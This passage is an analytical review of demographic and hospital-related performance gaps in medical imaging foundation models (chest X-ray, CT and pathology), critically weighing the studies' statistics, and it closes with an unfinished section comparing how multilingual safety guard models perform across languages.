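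This doesn't show that the foundation model's pretraining caused the difference. The ordinary network could adjust all its layers to CheXpert, while the foundation model stayed frozen, and Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. The foundation model was also pretrained on mostly Indian patients and then tested on Californian ones. But the audit has no results for Indian patients, so it doesn't show whether the gaps were larger in the Californian population.

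### CheXzero and three radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, audited CheXzero, a version of CLIP further trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports from MIMIC, a Boston hospital's collection. CheXzero works zero-shot, using pairs of captions such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Yang and colleagues tested it on MIMIC, two other American collections (CheXpert and one from the National Institutes of Health), PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam.

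On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on three conditions. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. The gaps were especially large between groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women compared with white men.

The direction of this result is plausible, but 666 images are few for such comparisons. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert's images. If the test images have the same make-up, about 36 of them show Black patients, perhaps half of those show women, and fewer still show women with a given disease. One more miss could change that group's miss rate by many percentage points. Yang and colleagues also averaged the three radiologists' results, which reduces chance differences between groups, but the model's results had no such averaging.

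Yang and colleagues report P values as small as 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these gaps. The values come from a rank-sum test, which checks whether the numbers in one list tend to be larger than those in another, but they do not state which numbers they ranked. They most likely ranked the 1,000 random resamples of the test images that they used for their confidence intervals. In the usual form of this test, 666 images split into two equal groups couldn't give a P value below about 10⁻¹¹⁰, however much the groups differed. If they did rank the resamples, the P values depend heavily on how many they drew, and drawing 10,000 from the same patients would have made the values far smaller.

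### Findings the model had no labels for

Yang and colleagues ran a harder test on PadChest, using 39,053 images that doctors had labelled by hand for a wide range of findings. They kept the 48 findings that had more than 100 images and on which CheXzero's AUC was at least 0.7. CheXzero's miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of the 48 findings. Its miss rates for people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80 differed by more than 20 points on 45 of them.

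The result for age is much stronger than that for sex, because chance can't plausibly explain 45 age gaps of more than 20 points. If a finding has 100 images, half of them of women, and the model misses 20 to 30% in both sexes, chance alone would produce a sex gap of more than 5 points about half the time. Some of the 48 findings have many more images than that, so chance probably doesn't explain all 31 sex gaps, but the evidence is weaker than the count suggests.

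The largest individual gaps are less reliable. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck), meaning the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. There were 163 images with these tubes, and if the patients' ages matched those of PadChest as a whole, only about 14 came from people aged 18 to 40. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is too narrow for 102 images. With equal numbers of men and women, sampling error alone would give an interval of at least ±12 points.

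Results for "no finding" were similar in MIMIC, the largest collection. CheXzero underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and Black women even more often. Among women, underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. In the groups with more underdiagnosis, the model also wrongly labelled fewer healthy people as sick. One would expect this pattern when some groups' scores are generally higher than others' and the same threshold is used for all.

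### Whether the models use what they encode

One explanation for the gaps is that models recognize a patient's sex, age or race and use it as a spurious cue. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could identify race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. Body-mass index didn't explain this ability. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, while the image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass index. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an MIT news article about later work by the same research team, Trafton writes that the models seem to use demographic traits as shortcuts in diagnosis.

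Yang and colleagues also found demographic information in CheXzero's embeddings. They took 480 MIMIC images, balanced by sex, age and race, and trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings. The AUC was 0.92 for recognizing women, 0.94 for people aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favored the classifier, because it learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice.

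The result for race is also weaker evidence than it looks. In their earlier paper, Glocker and colleagues ran the same kind of test on several frozen networks, using CheXpert images. A new classifier trained on the embeddings of their disease-detection network recognized Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was also 0.78 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 with one that had random weights. The photograph network can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, because it wasn't trained on X-rays. A new classifier can pick out information in the embeddings that the original disease classifier ignores, so finding race there is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses it.

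A network trained to predict disease, sex and race together had about the same AUC for disease as one trained on disease alone, which suggests that information about sex and race did little to help diagnosis. The paper cautions that its methods could miss weak links.

A more recent experiment supports their view. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze Rad-DINO and trained classifiers on the outputs of different layers. Black patients could be identified with an AUC of 0.88 from early layers and 0.95 from late ones. Some of the largest performance gaps nevertheless occurred with the early layers, whereas the late layers should have had the largest gaps if stronger encoding caused them. The study used one dataset and measured gaps only in AUC, which misses gaps caused by using the same threshold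 for every group.

### How much the test data explain

The other explanation is that the groups in the test data differ in ways that make disease harder or easier to see. Young patients may have milder disease, and a small effusion is harder to spot than a large one. Glocker and colleagues tested this idea by rebalancing the test data and by swapping the training data. The table gives the share of X-rays with some abnormality that the ordinary network labelled "no finding":

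| Test images | Training images | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert | MIMIC | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| CheXpert, rebalanced | CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC | MIMIC | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC | CheXpert | 19% | 19% | 25% |
| MIMIC, rebalanced | MIMIC | 20% | 19% | 21% |

Rebalancing the test data by age and disease rate removed the gap between Black and White patients on CheXpert and most of it on MIMIC. The choice of training data made almost no difference. The make-up of the test data therefore accounts for most of this network's racial gap on "no finding".

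For pleural effusion, however, the network still found only 72% of cases in Black patients on the rebalanced CheXpert images, compared with 78% in White and 80% in Asian patients. Part of the difference comes from the shared threshold, since the network also raised slightly fewer false alarms on Black patients, but J was lower for them as well. Faulty labels could be one cause. If doctors have tended to misdiagnose a group, their errors end up in the labels, and resampling doesn't remove them.

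*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the settings used to take an X-ray affect how well models recognize race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis. This partly fits both explanations, because the model uses a cue that correlates with race, but the cue comes from the equipment or its settings rather than the patient's body.

In the Boston data, the network labelled 25% of the abnormal X-rays of Black patients "no finding", against 19% for White patients. Even if the make-up of the test data explains this gap, it is still harmful because those patients would go undiagnosed. The explanation matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because removing racial information from the embeddings would do little about a gap that comes from age.

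### Gaps with and without a shift

In the same table, the gap in error rates between Black and White patients depended on which patients were tested, not on whether the model had moved. The network trained on CheXpert, in California, and the one trained in Boston both had a gap of 3 points in California and 6 points in Boston. Someone who saw only the CheXpert network's results could wrongly conclude that moving it had doubled the gap. The move did reduce accuracy. For White patients in Boston, the AUC on "no finding" was 0.82 for the Californian network and 0.85 for the local one. However, Glocker and colleagues chose new thresholds for each test, so the gap might be different at a hospital that kept the old threshold.

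Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with an ordinary supervised network of about the same accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC images that neither model had trained on, but the supervised network usually had smaller gaps on the other four datasets. Which model had smaller gaps therefore depended on the hospital, although this alone doesn't show that CheXzero's own gaps widened. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that a model that performs fairly across groups on data like its training data may not stay fair under a shift.

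The evidence for a drop in average performance is clearer. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues) tested linear classifiers trained on frozen embeddings from five foundation models, using mammograms from several countries. Performance was measured with F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. With the best model, MammoCLIP, classifiers for diagnosis averaged 0.73 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.32 on the others. MammoCLIP's embeddings cluster by dataset, so a classifier may learn features specific to one dataset. The datasets also differ in which diagnoses they contain (one has no benign cases), which probably accounts for part of the drop. Training one classifier on all the datasets raised the score to 0.65.

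Performance gaps between the sexes also exist when a model isn't moved to new data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that an ordinary network did better on men than on women in all three datasets it examined by sex. On CheXpert, the AUC averaged over six labels was 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women. Glocker and colleagues had found no difference in AUC between the sexes for "no finding" or pleural effusion in the original CheXpert test data, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which diseases one counts.

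### Pretraining on X-rays or on photographs

If a foundation model causes some of the gaps, its pretraining data may matter. Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, compared three models pretrained on photographs with three pretrained on X-rays. They fine-tuned every layer of all six on CheXpert, which avoids the audit's problem of a frozen model, and tested them on balanced data. Their group gap was the difference in AUC between the best and worst group, averaged over 14 labels. The table shows results for combinations of models, with AUC multiplied by 100:

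| Combined models | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on photographs | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Pretrained on X-rays | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |
| All six | 81.4 | 1.12 | 2.84 |

Models pretrained on X-rays were more accurate than those pretrained on photographs but had larger gaps between groups. The difference by sex is large in relative terms, while the difference by race is only 0.18 points and could easily be chance. All six models did worse on women on average, but better on women for pleural effusion. The photograph models did better on Black patients, and the X-ray models did better on White and Asian patients.

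The photograph models may be fairer partly because they were pretrained on more data. ImageNet, the smaller of the two photograph collections in the study, has about 1.3 million images, several times as many as the X-ray collections. When Khan and colleagues pretrained one type of model on two X-ray collections instead of only the smaller one, its sex gap fell from 1.58 to 1.29, its racial gap fell from 3.09 to 2.82, and its accuracy rose. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of patients from each racial group also narrowed the racial gaps, but the photograph models remained fairer in most comparisons.

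A small gap can also mean that a model does badly on everyone. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), DINOv2, a model trained on everyday images, had no significant gap between any of the sex or age groups on CheXpert, but it also had the lowest median score of the models compared.

Remedies that need less computation have had mixed results. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of ordinary X-ray networks with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. This narrowed the gaps by sex, age and race without reducing accuracy, and took far less computation than retraining the whole network. Yang and colleagues added the patient's group to CheXzero's prompt, such as "The female patient has pneumonia". The gaps shrank for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

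Newer systems, in which a language model calls on several chest X-ray tools, add more places where a gap can arise. *DUCX* (2026) audits these agents and divides the total gap into parts that come from which tools the agent uses, how it moves from one tool to the next, and how the language model reasons about the results.

### False alarms caused by other injuries

A model's false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of patients without the disease, who can differ from one another. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CT scans of patients with abdominal injuries. The task was to detect a bowel injury, which is rare but often fatal if doctors miss it. Only 71 of the 3,147 patients in the training data (2.3%) had one.

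Two of the five models tested were foundation models. MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, was used zero-shot, and Rad-DINO supplied frozen embeddings for a simple classifier. Both were trained mostly on chest images, so abdominal scans were probably out of distribution for them. The other three models were trained specifically for the task, and included the winner of a public competition.

Of the 100 patients in the main test set, 42 had a bowel injury and 58 had an injured liver, spleen or kidney but a healthy bowel. A further 50 patients had nothing wrong in the abdomen. Nobody in the groups of 58 and 50 had a bowel injury, so a difference in false alarms between them can't come from how common bowel injury is.

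| Model | Bowel injuries found | False alarms, healthy abdomen | False alarms, other organ injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 90.5% | 16.0% | 67.2% |
| Rad-DINO | 78.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Task-specific CNN | 73.8% | 4.0% | 44.8% |
| Task-specific transformer | 42.9% | 0% | 24.1% |
| Competition winner | 40.5% | 0% | 12.1% |

The foundation models had a sensitivity (the share of injuries found) of 79 to 91%. Their specificity (the share of uninjured bowels correctly cleared) was only 33 to 50% when another organ was injured. Raythatha and colleagues call this problem organ confusion. A torn liver releases fluid into the abdomen, and so can a torn bowel. A model that has learned to detect abnormalities in general may flag the fluid without identifying its source.

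They conclude that training on the task makes models less prone to this confusion, but the thresholds make that hard to judge. The competition winner raised few false alarms partly because it raised few alarms at all, and it missed 59.5% of the bowel injuries. The task-specific CNN found nearly as many injuries as Rad-DINO, and its false alarms rose by 41 percentage points, compared with 50 for Rad-DINO. With only 50 and 58 patients in the two groups, that difference could be chance. The 50 healthy patients also came from the training data, which may have improved the results on them for every model except MedCLIP, which wasn't trained on these scans. MedCLIP's rise in false alarms from 16% to 67% is therefore the most convincing evidence of confusion.

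Raythatha and colleagues estimate that at the natural bowel injury rate of 2.3%, only about 3% of the foundation models' alarms would be correct, while more than 99% of the patients they cleared would have no bowel injury. The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 97.7% of all patients have no bowel injury. The 3% figure is probably too low for a typical emergency department, because it assumes that every patient without a bowel injury has some other organ injury. The models raised far fewer false alarms on patients with no organ injury.

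## Pathology models: the hospital's trace in the tissue image

Embeddings of tissue slides cluster by hospital, much as those of mammograms cluster by dataset. Public archives usually record where each slide came from, so researchers can measure the effect and try to remove it through training.

### How a slide picks up a hospital's mark

A laboratory that receives a biopsy fixes the tissue with chemicals, cuts it into thin sections, stains them and scans the glass slides. The usual stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink. Every step varies between laboratories. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to disease. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*,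 call sensitivity to staining a major barrier to using pathology models in practice. Some variation is visible to the naked eye. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals side by side, and one hospital's is markedly more purple.

Pathology foundation models mostly learn without labels. In pretraining, they learn to capture patterns that recur across millions of image patches, which include a laboratory's stain colours as well as tumours. This becomes a problem when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the labelled data. If one hospital supplies mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign, stain colour becomes a spurious cue for the diagnosis, like the water background in photos of waterbirds.

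Older networks had the same weakness. *Machine learning can aid in prediction of IDH mutation* tested networks that predict this mutation in brain tumours. They were very accurate on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, but much less accurate on slides from another source. The paper attributes the drop to differences in fixation, processing and staining, and suggests that the networks may have partly learned patterns specific to the few centres in the archive.

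### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared how strongly disease and hospital shape a model's embeddings. They took 2,000 patches from TCGA slides, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the k patches with the most similar embeddings to each one. Their robustness index is

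R_k = Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_j = y_i) / Σ_i Σ_j 1(c_j = c_i)

where i runs over all patches, j runs over the k nearest neighbours of patch i, y is the cancer type and c is the centre. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The index therefore divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre.

Take a breast cancer patch from hospital A, with k = 10 and these made-up neighbours:

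| Neighbours | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 2 |
| Other cancers | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours share the patch's cancer type and seven share its hospital, so this patch alone would give 6/7, or about 0.86. A model's score is the first count summed over all patches, divided by the second count summed the same way. A score below 1 means neighbours share the hospital more often than the cancer type.

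De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models with k = 50. Nine scored below 1, with Phikon-v2 lowest at 0.74. The other, Virchow2, scored 1.2, up from 0.93 for Virchow. Newer versions usually scored higher than their predecessors, but Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon, which had 0.84.

A score of 1 is easy to reach, because the index compares the influence of disease with that of the hospital, and a model that captures neither can score 1. In this dataset, even embeddings made of random numbers would score about 1, because the five cancer types and the five centres happen to form groups of the same sizes.

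A simple classifier trained on the models' embeddings recognized the centre 93 to 99% of the time and the cancer type 69 to 83% of the time. The comparison somewhat disadvantages cancer type, because some patches contain too little information to identify it. Patches from the same slide also resemble each other and share a centre, which may inflate the figures for centres. Still, Phikon-v2 had both the highest accuracy on cancer type and the lowest robustness index, so someone choosing a model by its accuracy on this archive could easily pick the one most dependent on the hospital.

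The study's evidence on errors is more direct. De Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centres the neighbours of the wrongly predicted type came from. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, for which they had data from all five centres. If the hospital had no effect on which patches were neighbours, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The paper calls such patches "same-centre confounders", such as the three other cancers from hospital A in the example above. Similarity within a slide can't explain the result, because a patch of a different cancer always comes from a different slide.

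De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression also failed more often on the patches that the nearest-neighbour method misclassified because of their hospital, even though a more flexible classifier might learn to ignore the parts of the embedding that encode the hospital. This fits their explanation, although some of those patches may be hard for any classifier.

### PathoROB uses a different index

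All three researchers also worked on a larger study led by Jonah Kömen, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin AI institute that led the work. Kömen's team tested 20 foundation models and could identify the hospital from their embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

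PathoROB's main score is also called the robustness index, but the formula is different:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from other centres, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre, both summed over all patches. The formula excludes patches from the same slide, neighbours that share neither class nor centre, and neighbours that share both, whose closeness could come from either. The score runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds of neighbour are equally common.

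The breast cancer patch above has two SO neighbours and three OS neighbours (assuming none are from its own slide), so it scores 2/5, or 0.40, instead of 0.86. Real models show the same discrepancy. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 on de Jong's ratio, but Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, measured 0.47 for it on PathoROB. Reading the 0.74 on PathoROB's scale would therefore make a poor score look decent. The scores can't be converted either, because de Jong's ratio depends on neighbours that PathoROB discards.

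Even scores from the same formula may not be comparable, because studies set k differently. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used de Jong's ratio with k = 25 instead of 50, and PathoROB uses a different k for each dataset.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarized the PathoROB results before the journal published them. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and the correlation between training data size and model robustness was 0.692. BIFOLD adds that models that combine images with text reports were among the best.

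More data helps on average, but there are large exceptions. Grisi and colleagues computed PathoROB's index for 20 pathology models on Camelyon, the benchmark's lymph-node slides. Hibou-L, pretrained on more than a million slides, scored 0.013, while CONCH, trained on images and text with about 21,000 slides, scored 0.662. A model can also score well partly because it is poor at recognizing the hospital. DINOv2-B, an ordinary vision model pretrained on everyday photographs, scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue.

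### Training the mark away

The simplest repairs leave the foundation model unchanged and either adjust the colours of the images before the model processes them or correct the embeddings afterwards. BIFOLD reports that such methods substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not remove it. A finding by Filiot and colleagues may explain why. In their tests, the ability to match the same tissue across scanners developed gradually through the network's layers, and they concluded that correcting only the final embeddings is not enough. They concluded this even though, when they plotted one model's embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners, each scanner seemed to shift the whole cloud of points without changing its shape much, which subtracting the shift should correct.

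Two repairs from 2026 therefore change the model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that uses a public dataset in which researchers stained neighbouring sections of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each with seven scanners. Software aligned the 91 images, so a given location shows nearly the same tissue in all of them.

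At each training step, SPECTRA uses patches from 900 tissue locations, each imaged under the same two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch from one combination, the model must find the patch of the same location among the 900 from the other. All the candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the model has to rely on the tissue to find the match. The training updates small added modules that total less than 5% of the model's size, and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 steps.

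SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and most ended near 0.9. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, five of which were also in the SPECTRA study, and raised the average from 0.72 to 0.87. The table compares models that de Jong and colleagues had scored:

| Model | De Jong's ratio | PathoROB index before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
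|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.48 | not tested | 0.63 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The SPECTRA scores are somewhat inflated because SPECTRA used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training. Results were good but mixed on benchmarks that were not used for that decision. AUC across 38 slide-level tasks on another archive rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. On PathoROB's TCGA data, however, the share of neighbours with the same class fell for every model, by 0.010 to 0.030. On a separate set of TCGA images, scores dropped in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) got worse for four of the seven models.

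It is hard to tell whether the drop on TCGA means the model lost anything medically useful. Each source label in that archive stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a model that recognizes the source can identify the cancer without using any biology. Losing that ability would lower the score but do no medical harm. But the fine-tuning may also have removed useful information. The sections with different stains come from adjacent slices, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so SPECTRA may teach a model to ignore some real differences in tissue. De Jong and colleagues had also doubted that anyone could cleanly remove the hospital's trace, because hospitals treat different patients with different disease risks.

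Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance. That holds for their overall ranking, in which all ten models improved, though a few got slightly worse on individual benchmarks. The SPECTRA paper objects that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not described their training method or data in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the training. Outsiders can test the two released models but can't apply the method to other models.

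### CRoMa: a margin for each image

Grisi and colleagues found a weakness in PathoROB's index. A patch counts only if at least one of its k nearest neighbours is SO or OS. On Camelyon, only 10 to 46% of patches qualified, depending on the model, so two models may be scored on different patches.

Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every patch a score. Let a be the average distance from a patch to the five nearest patches of the same class from another hospital, and b the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. Then

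CRoMa = (b − a) / (b + a)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, and the patch is closer to patches of the same disease from another hospital than to patches of a different class from its own hospital. A negative margin means the reverse.

On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 of the 20 models had a positive median. But margins were zero or below on 9% of patches for GenBio-PathFM, the lowest share of any model, and on 99% for Hibou-L. Models with the same median could differ in this share, which was 22.5% for CONCH and 12.9% for Virchow2.

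CRoMa adds little to existing ways of ranking models. Its ranking on Camelyon correlates at 0.95 with that of PathoROB's index, and measuring how easily a classifier recognizes the hospital gives nearly the same order. A hospital could, however, use CRoMa to find patches with low margins and check whether they come from a particular kind of tumour or patient. Grisi and colleagues have not yet shown that this works in practice. CRoMa also can't find an unknown source of variation, because users have to specify the source, such as the hospital, in advance.

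### Whether a better index means fewer errors

None of these studies shows that a model with a better index makes fewer diagnostic errors at a new hospital. The SPECTRA paper states that its evidence does not measure diagnostic accuracy, and Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure robustness to distribution shift on specific medical tasks.

An experiment by Grisi and colleagues comes closest. They trained simple classifiers on frozen embeddings, gradually increasing how well the hospital predicted the class in the training data, from not at all to perfectly. They then measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each classifier lost on balanced test data. Models with a higher median CRoMa lost less. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets on hospitals from the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 on new hospitals or cohorts. PathoROB's index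 predicted this loss about as well as CRoMa on the hospitals from the training data.

This is good evidence that the indices predict how readily a classifier will pick up the hospital as a spurious cue. It is weaker evidence about how many errors the classifier will make, because the experiment measures each model's loss of accuracy against its own starting point. In a related test on whole prostate slides, a classifier built on Prov-GigaPath lost an average of 10.7% of its above-chance accuracy at a new site, slightly less than one built on another model, TITAN. But Prov-GigaPath's accuracy there was 54.8% before the researchers introduced any cue, and guessing gives 50%, so it had little above-chance accuracy to lose.

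A small study by Ebbert and Della Corte suggests otherwise. They trained classifiers to grade prostate cancer on eight slides and tested them on a ninth, repeating this for each slide. Virchow2, the best model on de Jong's ratio, graded 47.2% of patches correctly, tying for last place among seven models. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, did best with 59.7%, although its embeddings revealed most clearly which slide a patch came from. With only nine slides from one hospital, the study is far too small to be conclusive, and it didn't test the models on slides from other hospitals. It does show that training on the relevant tissue can matter more than ignoring which slide a patch came from.

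Tests on specific medical tasks are more encouraging but narrow. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that contrastive training made predictions of a lung cancer mutation more consistent across scanners while keeping or improving accuracy. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours, a rare and varied group, and deliberately varied the stain and scanner. Several foundation models, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. For a laboratory with one diagnostic task, adding such slides may be easier than fine-tuning the foundation model.

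Neither robustness index nor CRoMa includes a threshold, so they also can't show when a fixed threshold starts finding a different share of the positive cases. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that when laboratories rescan the same slides on another machine, AUC stays largely stable but the predicted probabilities shift. This changes the share found at a fixed threshold, as in the earlier made-up example of a monitor whose scores all fell by the same amount.

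### Racial gaps in pathology

Foundation models have done better on performance gaps between patient groups in pathology than the chest X-ray results would suggest. In the main study, *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Anurag Vaidya and coworkers trained models on TCGA and a European brain tumour collection, whose patients are mostly white, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and in TCGA.

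Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports gaps in correct classification between white and Black patients of 3.7% for types of breast cancer, 10.9% for types of lung cancer and 16% for a mutation in brain tumours. (The paper's abstract gives 3.0% for breast cancer.) Standard remedies, such as giving more weight to under-represented patients in training, made little difference. Foundation models narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Some of the groups were small, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

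This doesn't contradict the audit in which a frozen X-ray foundation model had larger gaps than a fully trained ordinary network, because the two studies compared different things. The pathology study's code, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, builds classifiers on features from a ResNet50 pretrained on everyday photographs and from two models pretrained on tissue, CTransPath and UNI. Replacing photograph features with tissue features allows a bigger improvement than the X-ray comparison did, whose baseline was already fully trained.

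In December 2025, Harvard Medical School reported that several newer major pathology models still detected and distinguished cancers less well for some gender, racial and age groups than for others. The researchers proposed a training framework, FAIR-Path, that reduced these differences.

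## Safety classifiers outside English

A guard model may have to classify messages in languages and scripts that are rare in its training data. If it is less accurate on these messages, it may block more harmless ones from people who write in those languages, let more harmful ones through, or both.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design for a guard model. The model receives instructions, a safety policy, a list of harm categories such as violence and self-harm, and the conversation to classify. It then writes "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", followed by the category of harm. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so an operator can also set a threshold on the probability of "unsafe".

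The "controversial" label works like a second threshold, because an operator can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). To create the label, the Qwen Team trained a strict and a lenient version of the model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then gave the label to examples that the two versions classified differently.

This choice affects some languages far more than others. On RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose mode lowered its F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English and from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic. An operator who tested the two modes only in English would badly underestimate how much F1 drops in Arabic.

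### Training data from translation

Labelled safety data is scarce outside English, and translating English data is cheaper than labelling new examples. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard model on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million of these come from an English dataset and its machine translations, which kept the labels of the English originals. The rest are real conversations between people and chatbots.

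Speakers of each language judged 50 samples to check the translations. The majority label was nearly always the same for the original and the translation, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Individual annotators agreed much less with one another about what counts as harmful (0.46).

Translated training data helps guard models classify text in other languages. WildGuard, a guard model trained on an English dataset, had an F1 on RTP-LX of 93.9% in English and 17.3% in Arabic. PolyGuard, whose training data includes a translation of that dataset, had 91.2% in English and 84.9% in Arabic.

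Text translated from English differs from what people write in other languages. It covers topics that came up in English, and it usually uses a language's standard script, whereas many people type Hindi or Bangla in Latin letters. If a classifier trained on translations does worse on text people write themselves, a translated test set won't reveal it. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate to build both the training and the test data for a guard model covering ten Indian languages.

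The guard model Qwen3Guard is trained on more Chinese (26.6% of its data) than English (21.9%), with machine translation into 15 additional languages. Its developers say it supports 119 languages, but 13 of them account for about 94% of the safety data. For most of the others, it has to rely on what it learned about them in pretraining.

### Harmless look-alikes and implicit hate

Many toxic messages are easy to detect because they contain obvious insults. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) chose messages whose vocabulary is misleading. They used HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, two public test suites that together cover eleven languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the test cases.

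The sample for each language included 882 to 973 harmless messages that share words with hate speech. Some mention a minority group, some swear for emphasis, and some quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The sample also included 138 to 145 messages of implicit hate, which demean a group without using slurs, profanity or explicit insults. A filter that relies on vocabulary would tend to flag the harmless messages and pass the implicit hate.

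They tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, Qwen3Guard in a small and a large version (0.6 and 8 billion parameters), and PolyGuard. For Qwen3Guard they counted only "unsafe" as an alarm, which is the loose mode. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in five of the languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: false alarms | Misses | AUC | PolyGuard: false alarms | Misses | AUC | Native annotators |
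|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
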